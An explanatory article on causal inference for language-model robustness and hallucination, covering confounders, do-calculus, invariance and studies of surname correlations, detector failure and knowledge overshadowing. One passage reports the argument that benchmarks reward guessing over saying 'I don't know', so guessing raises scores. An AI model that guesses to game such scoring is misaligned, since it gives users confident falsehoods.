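# Causal inference for robustness and hallucination in large language models

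## Causal graphs, confounders and interventions in language models

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies how changing one quantity would affect another. It developed in fields such as medicine and economics, where researchers often cannot run the experiment they want and have to work from records. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models, mainly to two of their faults. The models' accuracy can drop when the data change, and they can hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or lacks support in the source text.

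A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. This is written P(next token | text), where the bar means "given". To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the real continuations in a huge collection of text as probable as possible. Developers then usually refine the model with demonstrations and human judgements of its answers, a stage called post-training.

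Any correlation that improves the prediction serves this objective, whatever its origin. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the risk with an imagined medical classifier. A research centre collects patient records from several hospitals and trains the classifier to detect a diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in house style, such as the boilerplate at the top of each record, so the boilerplate helps to predict the diagnosis. At a hospital outside the training set, the boilerplate is different and accuracy falls. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y differs between training and use. Inputs from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

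A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong birthday, while a faithfulness hallucination is a claim unsupported by the text supplied with the request, such as when a summary of a medical record mentions a drug absent from the record. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draw a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) uses a narrower definition that excludes miscalculations and false statements that come from errors in the training data, such as "The Earth is flat". The wider definition, which counts any fluent falsehood, suits causal work better because that work largely involves tracing errors back to the data.

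### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, with no cycles. The graph becomes a structural causal model when every variable has an equation, Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, εᵢ), where the parents are the nodes with arrows into Xᵢ and εᵢ is random noise. The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. A missing arrow rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow, so most of a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows.

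A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In the hospital example, the site is the confounder because it influences both the record's style and how often the disease occurs. A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Causes that are independent in general may correlate among cases with a particular value of the collider. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film data. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but horror films do so only when they are excellent, horror correlates with high scores in the training set, even if genre and quality are independent among all films.

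A spurious correlation is an association between two variables that does not reflect an effect of one on the other and can vanish when the data change. A non-causal factor is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

### Film reviews from two sites

Suppose film reviews come in equal numbers from two sites. One director's name appears in 80% of the reviews on site A and 20% of those on site B. Critics on site A are more generous, so 90% of their reviews are positive, compared with 30% on site B. The name has no effect on the verdict, so the causal graph has only two arrows, from site to name and from site to verdict.

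Reviews on A that mention the name make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the total, and those on B make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Four in five of the reviews with the name therefore come from A, and

P(positive | name) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Among reviews without the name, the mix of sites is reversed and the share of positive reviews is 0.42. A program trained on these reviews would learn a strong association between the name and praise, because reviews with the name are positive 36 percentage points more often.

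Now imagine an editor who inserts the name into every review on both sites. Its presence no longer carries any information about the site. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X) for an intervention of this sort, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts all the arrows into it. The share of positive reviews after the editor's work is

P(positive | do(name)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

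An editor who deleted the name everywhere would also get 0.60, so the causal effect of the name is zero, as it should be.

The calculation is an instance of back-door adjustment. A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, such as name ← site → verdict. If a set of observed variables Z blocks every such path and contains no effect of X, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

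Ordinary conditioning and adjustment both average P(y | x, z) over the sites, but with different weights. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x), uses P(z | x), the 80-to-20 split among reviews with the name, while adjustment uses P(z), the 50-to-50 split among all reviews. If every direct cause of X is observed, those causes form a valid adjustment set Z, as described in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*.

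The formula also needs data in which each site's reviews sometimes include the name and sometimes omit it, a requirement Feder and colleagues call positivity. If site A printed the name in every review, nobody could learn from the records how its critics judge films when the name is absent. They also list a harder requirement, conditional ignorability, which amounts to assuming that Z includes all the confounders. The records alone cannot confirm that assumption, and it is especially doubtful for text, because tone, topic and politeness may all influence both variables and none of them is labeled.

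Often nobody recorded the confounder at all. Front-door adjustment gets around this with the help of a mediator M, on three conditions: every directed path from X to Y runs through M, no open back-door path connects X with M, and X blocks every back-door path between M and Y. The stock illustration is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and cancer (Y), with an unmeasured genetic disposition that might encourage both smoking and cancer. Since nothing confounds smoking and tar, P(m | do(x)) is simply P(m | x). A back-door path does connect tar and cancer, but it runs through smoking, so the back-door formula with X as the adjusting variable gives P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′). Chaining these results yields

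P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The formula no longer contains the hidden confounder, but using it requires assuming that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and assumptions that strong are rarely easy to accept. Some researchers apply the formula to language models, with the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, as the mediator.

Both formulas concern populations. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether a particular review would have been positive if the critic had not mentioned the director. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that causal graphs do not directly represent such outcomes. One has to infer the noise terms from what happened, change the one variable and recompute the rest through the equations. Nobody can observe both versions of the same case, so a counterfactual about a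 critic always depends on a model of the critic.

### Why causal relations should survive a shift

If the name's frequencies on the two sites are swapped, so that it appears in 20% of the reviews on A and 80% of those on B, while the critics stay as generous or as harsh as before, P(positive | name) falls from 0.78 to 0.42. P(positive | do(name)) stays at 0.60. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever the name appears and "negative" otherwise is right 68% of the time before the swap and 32% after it. Always predicting "positive" is right 60% of the time in both periods, so using the name improves on that baseline only before the swap.

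Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general principle that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same across environments, provided that the changes do not act on Y itself and that Y has no hidden confounder. In this example, the direct cause of the verdict (Y) is the site, so the shares of 90% and 30% hold however often critics mention directors. If the critics on site A became harsher, that would be an intervention on Y, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

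It is the mechanism that survives, and a number computed with do() need not. P(positive | do(name)) averages over the sites, so it moves if one of them grows:

| Quantity | Original data | Naming rates swapped | Original rates, 80% of reviews from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share positive on site A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share positive on site B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share positive among reviews with the name | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
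| Share positive if an editor inserts the name everywhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Peters and colleagues also use the principle in reverse to search for causes. They test every set of candidate variables, keep the sets for which the distribution of Y given the set is the same in all environments, and accept as causes only the variables that all the kept sets share. If only the naming rates in the film data are swapped, this search would find no causes, because the overall share of positive reviews stays at 0.60 and so even the empty set passes. If the period in which A supplies 80% of the reviews is added, only sets that include the site pass. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one yeast gene varied more under interventions on other genes than without them, but the difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene. The second gene is therefore a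 plausible cause but not a proven one, since several sets can pass the same test. Training methods that look for invariant features have the same problem, and Feder and colleagues warn that separating causes from other features may take data from a very large number of environments.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues apply the same idea as a requirement on predictors. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed had Z taken the value z and all else been equal. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. In their film example, replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change the predicted star rating.

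Counterfactuals are easier to test in text than in medicine, because anyone can edit a review and run a program on both versions, whereas a patient cannot both take and not take a drug. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a related test on texts that people had rewritten to reverse the correct label. Ordinary classifiers lost 10 to 37% of their accuracy on the rewritten texts. Adding automatically generated counterfactuals to the training data raised accuracy on those texts by 12 to 25% over the ordinary classifier. These were small classification tasks, and the program generated counterfactuals by swapping words for their antonyms, which produces only a narrow range of the possible counterfactual texts.

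Nobody can write out X(z) for every text and every z, so Veitch and colleagues derive signatures of invariance that can be checked in observed data. The signature depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In film reviews, the verdict Y comes first and shapes the text. An invariant predictor must then satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that its output does not depend on Z among reviews with the same true verdict. When Y is instead readers' votes on whether a product review was helpful, the text comes first and shapes the votes. If Z and the votes share a confounder and there is no selection, an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z, without conditioning on Y.

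Training with the wrong condition can penalise a classifier that makes no mistakes. With the two film sites as Z, a classifier that reads every verdict correctly labels positive reviews "positive" on both sites, so it meets the condition for film reviews. But it also labels 90% of the reviews on A positive and 30% of those on B, so it would be penalised under the condition for helpfulness votes, which requires predictions to be unconditionally independent of the site.

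Passing the right test is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because the test concerns distributions while the definition concerns each individual text. Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about distribution shift. Suppose new data differ from the training data only in the spurious link between Z and Y, with the causal relations and the overall share of each label unchanged. If the label causes the text, the most accurate invariant predictor on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor on the new data. The result requires further assumptions if the text causes the label.

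### The data and the model have different graphs

The graphs so far represent the process that produced the data, including sites, critics and reviews. A graph can also represent the computation of a trained model, with prompts and internal activations as causes and outputs as effects. *CausaLM* (2020), an early study of this second kind, examines what a given neural network would have predicted under different conditions. Liu and colleagues survey later work that alters prompts or internal components and records how the output changes. The meaning of "confounder" depends on which of these two processes the graph represents.

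Consider someone typing a prompt into a finished model. The output depends on the prompt, on the weights and on the random numbers used in sampling. The user sets the prompt from outside, and the weights stay the same whatever the user types. No variable in this graph has arrows into both the prompt and the output, so there is no back-door path, and for the fixed model

P(output | prompt) = P(output | do(prompt)).

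Changing one word of a prompt is an intervention, so comparing the outputs is an experiment on the model, provided it is repeated often enough to average out the randomness of sampling. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked "what is the bird's nest?" with a lowercase "w", described the National Stadium in Beijing. With a capital "W", it described structures that birds build. One pair of answers might differ by chance, but if the difference persists under repetition, the capital letter is a cause of the output, even though it does not affect which answer is right.

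The film reviews illustrate the same point numerically. A classifier that learned the original data faithfully, with the name as its only input, returns 0.78 with the name and 0.42 without it. The name therefore changes the classifier's output by 0.36, although it has no effect on the critics' verdicts. Both figures are correct because they belong to different causal graphs. The confounding arose in the reviews used for training, before anyone entered a prompt. So when a study draws an arrow from a confounder to the prompt of a fixed model, the arrow has to represent how the training texts arose, or perhaps how users choose what to ask. Logs of real conversations are observational data in the ordinary sense, since people who ask hard questions may also phrase them differently.

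Confounding in the data can also distort how a model continues its own text. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but isn't told where the prize is before each choice. In those records, whichever box the expert opened held the prize, so P(prize | box 1) = 1 and P(prize | box 2) = 1. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, since the records give no reason to prefer either, and then predicts a prize with certainty.

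The position of the prize is the confounder here, a cause of both the expert's choice and the result. Treating the model's own choice as an intervention repairs the calculation:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have generally seen the menu, so their statement is evidence about it. The model treats the same sentence as evidence even when it generated the sentence itself without seeing the menu. They conclude that a model should condition on text from outside and treat its own text as an intervention. They are working with the graph of the data, in which a customer's remark carries information about the menu, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the point about prompts. Their argument rests on calculations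 for toy problems, not measurements on a language model. They add that the problem shrinks when the visible text already reveals the hidden factor, as a long prompt often might.

### Hallucination and distribution shift

Robustness researchers have tended to treat hallucination as part of their own subject. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies it under out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, alongside the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It defines a robust model as one that either answers correctly or declines to answer when the data shift. A model that fails to recognise an unfamiliar situation produces a wrong answer instead. The survey gives the example of a driving system that has never encountered extreme weather and mistakes blurred lights in fog for pedestrians. It also discusses knowledge that changes after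 training, when retraining all the weights is impractical.

The classification suits a question about last week's election but fits other cases much less well. Zhang and colleagues themselves list random sampling, overconfidence and excessive reliance on correlation among the causes of hallucination, and none of these requires a shift. Even in the original film data, a program that treats the director's name as a sign of praise misclassifies 22% of the reviews that contain it.

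Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. They assume training data without a single error and compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge: count a statement as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. If the judge is often wrong, the writer must be too. Their bound is

error rate of generation ≥ 2 × (error rate of judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

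where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after ordinary training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the judging cannot be good, because no pattern connects people with their birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The test questions may come from exactly the same distribution as the training text.

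Other mistakes are harder to attribute to missing information. In tests in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the prompt contained the word. Kalai and colleagues also argue that post-training fails to remove hallucinations partly because benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

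In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the data, such as references to books and articles, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. One possible explanation for those errors is a misleading correlation in the data, which is where causal methods have the most to offer.

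### The claim that hallucination is a causal failure

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that hallucination is entirely a matter of "causal blindness". On his account, next-token training fits P(Y | X), but reliable answers require P(Y | do(X)), which cannot be derived from any amount of passively collected data without causal assumptions. He supports this with a theorem about environments that share one structural causal model. A predictor that uses spurious features must do badly in some environment, while one that uses only the causal features does as well as possible in all of them. Ordinary training on a single environment will pick up spurious features whenever they improve prediction.

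The core mathematics of P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) is standard, and the film example is a small case of it. The theorem is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that a feature with a stable relation to Y is "invariant and hence causal", while Peters and colleagues state explicitly that invariance does not single out the causes. If critics print a star rating that always matches their verdict, the stars predict the verdict on every site without causing it. Unstable features are not always spurious either. Feder and colleagues mention the word "boring", which may count more against a book than against a kitchen appliance but bears directly on the verdict in both cases.

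A truthful answer also may not need P(Y | do(X)). No prompt affects when a person was born. If a birthday is missing from the training data, there is no confounder to adjust for, and an interventional distribution would not supply the date. Conversely, a model can be right about causes by repeating what people have written about them. Wu and colleagues adopt the phrase "causal parrots" for this and regard it as a serious limitation, but a model that repeats that smoking causes cancer is not hallucinating. They share Fokoué's view that reliance on correlation contributes to hallucination, and they collect causal remedies for every stage of a model's development and use, from counterfactual training texts to changes in the prompt.

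Fokoué tests his theorem on synthetic data. In one simulation, the sign of a spurious feature flips between training and testing, and squared error rises by a factor of about 18 for an ordinary predictor and 1.06 for one with causal adjustment. However, the adjusted predictor receives the confounder itself as an input, which no one can supply to a language model. In another simulation, a colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and disagrees with it 98% of the time in testing. Accuracy drops to 14% for the ordinary predictor and stays near 85% for one given only the shape. None of the simulations involves a language model, and Fokoué concedes that the causal model of language generation needed for counterfactual inference does not yet exist.

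His remedy also doesn't directly address the cause he identifies. He traces hallucination to next-token training but proposes changing the reward model, a separate model trained on preference judgements that scores answers during post-training. Back-door adjustment would average out the effect of spurious features on its scores. This might discourage a bad pattern in the answers, but it would leave the correlations learned during next-token training in place unless post-training happened to undo them. His evidence from actual language models comes from an experiment by other researchers on family names and the personal facts associated with them in the training data.

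## How a correlation between surnames and personal facts produces false answers

People whose surnames end in "kov" were often born in Russia, although many were born elsewhere. In an experiment that Fokoué cites, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built correlations like this into thousands of made-up biographies, trained language models on them and then asked the models about people who were not in the data. The stronger the correlation between surname and birthplace, the more often the models gave the birthplace that the surname suggested, and the worse standard hallucination detectors performed.

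In the natural causal graph outside the experiment, ancestry is a confounder that influences both surname and birthplace, so changing someone's surname does not change where they were born. In the synthetic data, the surname does influence the birthplace, because the program that generated the biographies picked the surname first and let it affect the choice of birthplace. A model that reads only the finished biographies can't tell these graphs apart, since both can produce the same joint distribution of names and places. The results would therefore hold equally for a surname that really did influence the fact. In both cases, the problem is that the surname does not determine the fact for any one person.

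### Twenty thousand invented people

Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 people. Each had six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Names consisted of a first, middle and last name drawn at random from separate lists. A coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, set the strength of the correlation. Every surname had an associated value of an attribute, such as a particular birth city. With probability ρ a person received that value, and otherwise the program drew one uniformly from all the possible values. With K possible values,

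P(associated value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

The pretraining data contained 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000 people. One biography describes Gracie Tessa Howell, who was born in Camden, New Jersey, and studied biomedical engineering. Fine-tuning, a second round of training, used 30 questions and answers about each person in half of this group. The remaining people were for testing. The texts never contradict the profiles, so the models could not have copied their mistakes from the data.

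Most of the models were small GPT-2-style networks trained from scratch, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also continued training a partly trained version of SmolLM2-1.7B on a mixture of web pages and the biographies.

They then tried five ways of detecting hallucinations:

- Perplexity is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens of its own answer.
- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.
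- Window entropy is the same quantity within a short sliding stretch of text.
- The attention score summarises how strongly the network relates the tokens to one another.
- A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to separate true from false answers using the network's internal activations.

For the models trained from scratch, the test set had 2,000 people from the pretraining data and a set of impostors, made by changing people's middle names. The models answered questions about where the people in both groups were born. A detector had to pick out the answers about impostors, which were hallucinations because no such people existed. Its score is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random true answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

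Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but the AUROC of all five fell as ρ rose. By ρ = 0.9 most were no longer reliable, both in the small models and in SmolLM2. Wang and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so the trend is more certain than any exact value. Accuracy also fell, as did the share of hallucinations caught when false alarms are limited to 5% of true answers. As ρ rose, the models became more likely to give an unknown person the birthplace associated with the surname, which confirms that they had learned the planted correlation.

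### Why confidence stops being informative

A small calculation helps explain the decline. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and a model has learned the statistics of surnames exactly. If a person is absent from its training data, the model can use only their surname to predict where they were born.

| ρ | Probability of the likeliest city | Perplexity of that answer | Entropy in bits |
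|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An answer recalled with complete certainty has a perplexity of 1 and an entropy of 0. A guess is easy to distinguish from such an answer at ρ = 0 but looks almost the same at ρ = 0.9. If recall were perfect, a detector could still separate a probability of 0.90 from one of 1.00. But real models remember some people better than others, so their probabilities for known people vary and can easily overlap with those that a surname alone produces.

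A stronger correlation between surnames and personal facts can also make a model's guesses more accurate. If the unfamiliar people were real and followed the same statistics, guessing from the surname would be wrong for 99 in 100 of them at ρ = 0 but for only about 10 in 100 at ρ = 0.9, though the remaining errors would be harder to spot. The experiment counts every answer about an impostor as a hallucination. This is a fair test of whether the model knows whom it has read about, but it doesn't measure how often a model would be wrong about real people it hasn't read about.

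The impostors are also especially hard to detect because each shares a first name and surname with somebody in the data, so the detector has to rely on an unfamiliar middle name. But for SmolLM2, Wang and colleagues instead used 2,000 randomly generated people who were absent from the training data, and detection still deteriorated. The difficulty of detecting an unfamiliar middle name is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

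The researchers set ρ themselves and held the rest of the set-up fixed, so this is an intervention on the training data. It supports the causal conclusion that, in these models, strengthening the correlation makes hallucinations harder to detect, but not Fokoué's stronger claim that hallucination comes entirely from mistaking correlation for causation. At ρ = 0 the surname carries no information about the birthplace, yet the models still invented birthplaces, and those were the hallucinations the detectors caught.

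### Teaching the models to say "I don't know"

Refusal fine-tuning is meant to prevent hallucinations rather than detect them. Wang and colleagues added questions about unfamiliar people to the fine-tuning data, each with the answer "I don't know". They measured recall on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unknown ones, averaged over the six attributes. The known and unknown people's names had the same distribution, so a model could not learn to refuse certain names.

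As ρ rose, the models refused less often when they should have refused and answered correctly less often when they could have answered. Recall fell mostly because the models said "I don't know" about people in their training data, rather than because they gave wrong answers. A refusal threshold set too high or too low would have worsened one measure and improved the other. Both got worse, so the models had evidently become less able to tell familiar people from unfamiliar ones.

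One possible reason is that a strong correlation reduces the benefit of remembering individuals. In the example with 100 cities, memorising a person's birthplace reduces prediction error by 6.6 bits at ρ = 0 but by only 1.1 bits on average at ρ = 0.9. Training would then do less to make the model store facts that distinguish people who share a surname. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

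Larger models did no better. Recall and refusal both fell as ρ rose at every size tested, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. This range is narrow by current standards, so the result can't rule out an improvement in models hundreds of times larger. Models that had learned to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people were also no more likely to refuse questions about other attributes.

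The correlation doesn't have to involve names. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Without the link, perplexity detected false answers almost perfectly (AUROC near 1), but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

Hallucination detectors can also pick up spurious correlations. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of leading detectors on RAGTruth, a widely used dataset, came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. When they controlled for this, the leading methods did no better than linear probes, and on data from other distributions all the methods they analysed were close to chance. A detector that scores well on one benchmark may therefore be weak because of spurious correlations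 both in the language model's training data and in its own. Some researchers hope to build better detectors using causal variables inside the language model.

### GPT-5 and the overlap of Wikipedia articles

Nobody can set ρ in the training data of a finished commercial model. Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute and tested it on four models: GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the most common answer counted as its answer. The researchers then took the people, places and organisations named in the question and the answer, and calculated how much their Wikipedia articles overlap:

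J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

If 100 articles mention one entity, 50 mention another and 10 mention both, J is 10/140, or about 0.07. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J, assuming that more overlap means a stronger association in the training data.

Average confidence rose with overlap, whether measured by the models' own ratings from 1 to 5 or by the share of the ten runs that agreed. The researchers also applied the five detectors to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, whose internals can be inspected. All five detectors got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

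The model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps more with the ACM (0.0785) than with the Academy (0.0099), which fits the idea that the model relied on what is typical of her profession. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so texts about Adve herself may have misled the model too.

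This part of the study is observational, and several things besides spurious correlation could produce the pattern. Most seriously, J depends on the model's own answer. A model that lacks the relevant fact may give a different obscure name in each run, and its most common answer will then tend to overlap little with the question. In that case, low confidence would cause the low overlap rather than result from it. Question type may also be a confounder, because questions about organisations may have few plausible answers, all often mentioned with the subject, while questions about dates or minor works have many.

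Overlap also doesn't distinguish misleading associations from informative ones. For example, Paris and France appear in many of the same articles because Paris is the capital of France. If the confidence averages include correct answers, some of the rise could come from groups in which the models know more. A stronger test would compare questions of the same type, with equally well-known subjects and the same number of plausible answers, or vary the associations in the training data of a large open model. The result is consistent with the controlled experiment but doesn't confirm that the same mechanism operates in GPT-5.

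### A theorem about confidence thresholds

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why checking confidence fails to detect hallucinations. They simplify the problem to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person was born in Russia, with the answers coded as +1 and −1. A predictor f gives each person x a number f(x), whose sign is the answer and whose size |f(x)| is the confidence. A detector flags the answer as a possible hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ.

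People fall into two regions. In the correlated region, features such as the surname predict the answer with 99% accuracy. In the noisy region, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a model can answer reliably only by remembering the individual. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the best prediction from features alone is the average answer. In the correlated region, this is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 where "yes" is typical and −0.98 where "no" is typical. In the noisy region, it is 0.

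The theorem concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a new point from the answers at similar training points. Under certain conditions this method can show benign overfitting, in which the predictor reproduces every training answer exactly, including the odd ones, and still makes good predictions elsewhere. Let f_N be such a predictor trained on N people. For a new person x in the correlated region,

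E|f_N(x)| ≥ 0.98 − U_N, with U_N = C / (δN^α),

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The average E runs over possible training sets, and C and α are positive constants. For a new person in the noisy region, the average confidence is at most U_N.

Good generalisation means that the average squared distance between f_N and the best prediction shrinks as N grows. By Markov's inequality, a quantity with a small average can be large only rarely, so f_N is close to the best prediction for almost all new people. In the correlated region, the best prediction has confidence 0.98. As U_N goes to zero, the model's confidence for almost all new people in that region therefore exceeds any fixed τ below 0.98, and the detector accepts the answers about them.

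Wang and colleagues prove companion results for two other kinds of predictor, and the contrast shows what detection would cost:

| Predictor | Confidence for a remembered person in the noisy region | Confidence for a new person in the noisy region | Confidence for a new person in the correlated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual exceptions | Near 0 | Near 0 | About 0.98 |
| Only memorises | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
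| Memorises and generalises (benign overfitting) | 1 | Near 0 | About 0.98 |

A language model that only memorised its training data would be ideal for detecting hallucinations, because it would have no confidence in anything it had not seen. But it would be of little use, because it would have learned no patterns, including those involving surnames. A useful model has to generalise, and some confident errors come with that ability.

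The theorem does not rule out a useful confidence threshold just above 0.98. A predictor that reproduces its training data exactly has a confidence of 1 for everyone it remembers, so in this idealised setting a threshold of 0.99 would eventually separate remembered people from new ones. More generally, if the correlation fails for a fraction η of people, the useful thresholds lie between 1 − 2η and 1. This range narrows as the correlation gets stronger, and it would be hard to use in a model with imperfect recall. The theorem also covers only output confidence, so it does not explain why linear probes failed. A probe reads the internal activations and could in principle find a sign there that a person is unfamiliar.

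Extending the argument from kernel regression to language models relies on a known result that extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression during training. Actual language models, however, have finite width, learn to predict tokens, and use features that change during training. In a simulation with a small neural network, AUROC did fall as predicted when the correlated region grew.

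### Knowledge overshadowing

The impostors were absent from the training data, but researchers have also studied why models make mistakes about facts that were in it. In an example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model was asked about a very famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "Machine learning" had outweighed "African", an effect the paper calls knowledge overshadowing.

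Formally, two groups of training statements share most of their wording, X, and differ in a few tokens. Statements with the tokens a lead to the answer A, and statements with the tokens b lead to the answer B. If the first group is much larger, a model given X with b may still answer A, because its prediction has degraded from P(answer | X, b) towards P(answer | X). The measure of the effect is a ratio,

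R = P(A | X, b) / P(A | X, a).

R is the rate of the false answer divided by the rate at which the model recalls the common fact correctly. A model that ignored the distinguishing tokens altogether would have R = 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere. They varied three quantities one at a time. Popularity P is the number of statements of the common kind for each statement of the rare kind, from 2 to 100. Relative length L is the length of the whole condition divided by that of the distinguishing tokens, from 1 to 100. Size S is the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion. In each case hallucination rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity, for example

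R(P) = α log(P/P_c),

where α and P_c are constants estimated from the data. Every doubling of P should then add the same amount to R. The law fitted to random tokens predicted hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8.0%, which would mean predicting 54% where the true rate is 50%.

Detailed figures from a preceding study give a sense of how far the law holds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured the relative hallucination rate for several tasks and models:

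| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, time of an event | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J-6B, place of an event | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-160M, random tokens | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B, random tokens | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

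The rates rise with the imbalance, but unevenly. For GPT-J, the rate rose by 12 percentage points from 25:1 to 50:1 and by 24 from 50:1 to 100:1. For the smallest Pythia model, the corresponding increases were 18 and 3, as the rate approached its ceiling. The logarithmic law can describe only a middle range, because a logarithm grows without limit and would eventually exceed that ceiling.

The claim about size is also weaker than the claim about popularity. Llama-2-7B hallucinated far more than Pythia-410M, but the two belong to different families, so they differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the largest model did worse than the smallest at 10:1 and 25:1 and better at 50:1 and 100:1. Still, these figures are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that making a model bigger does not reliably solve the problem.

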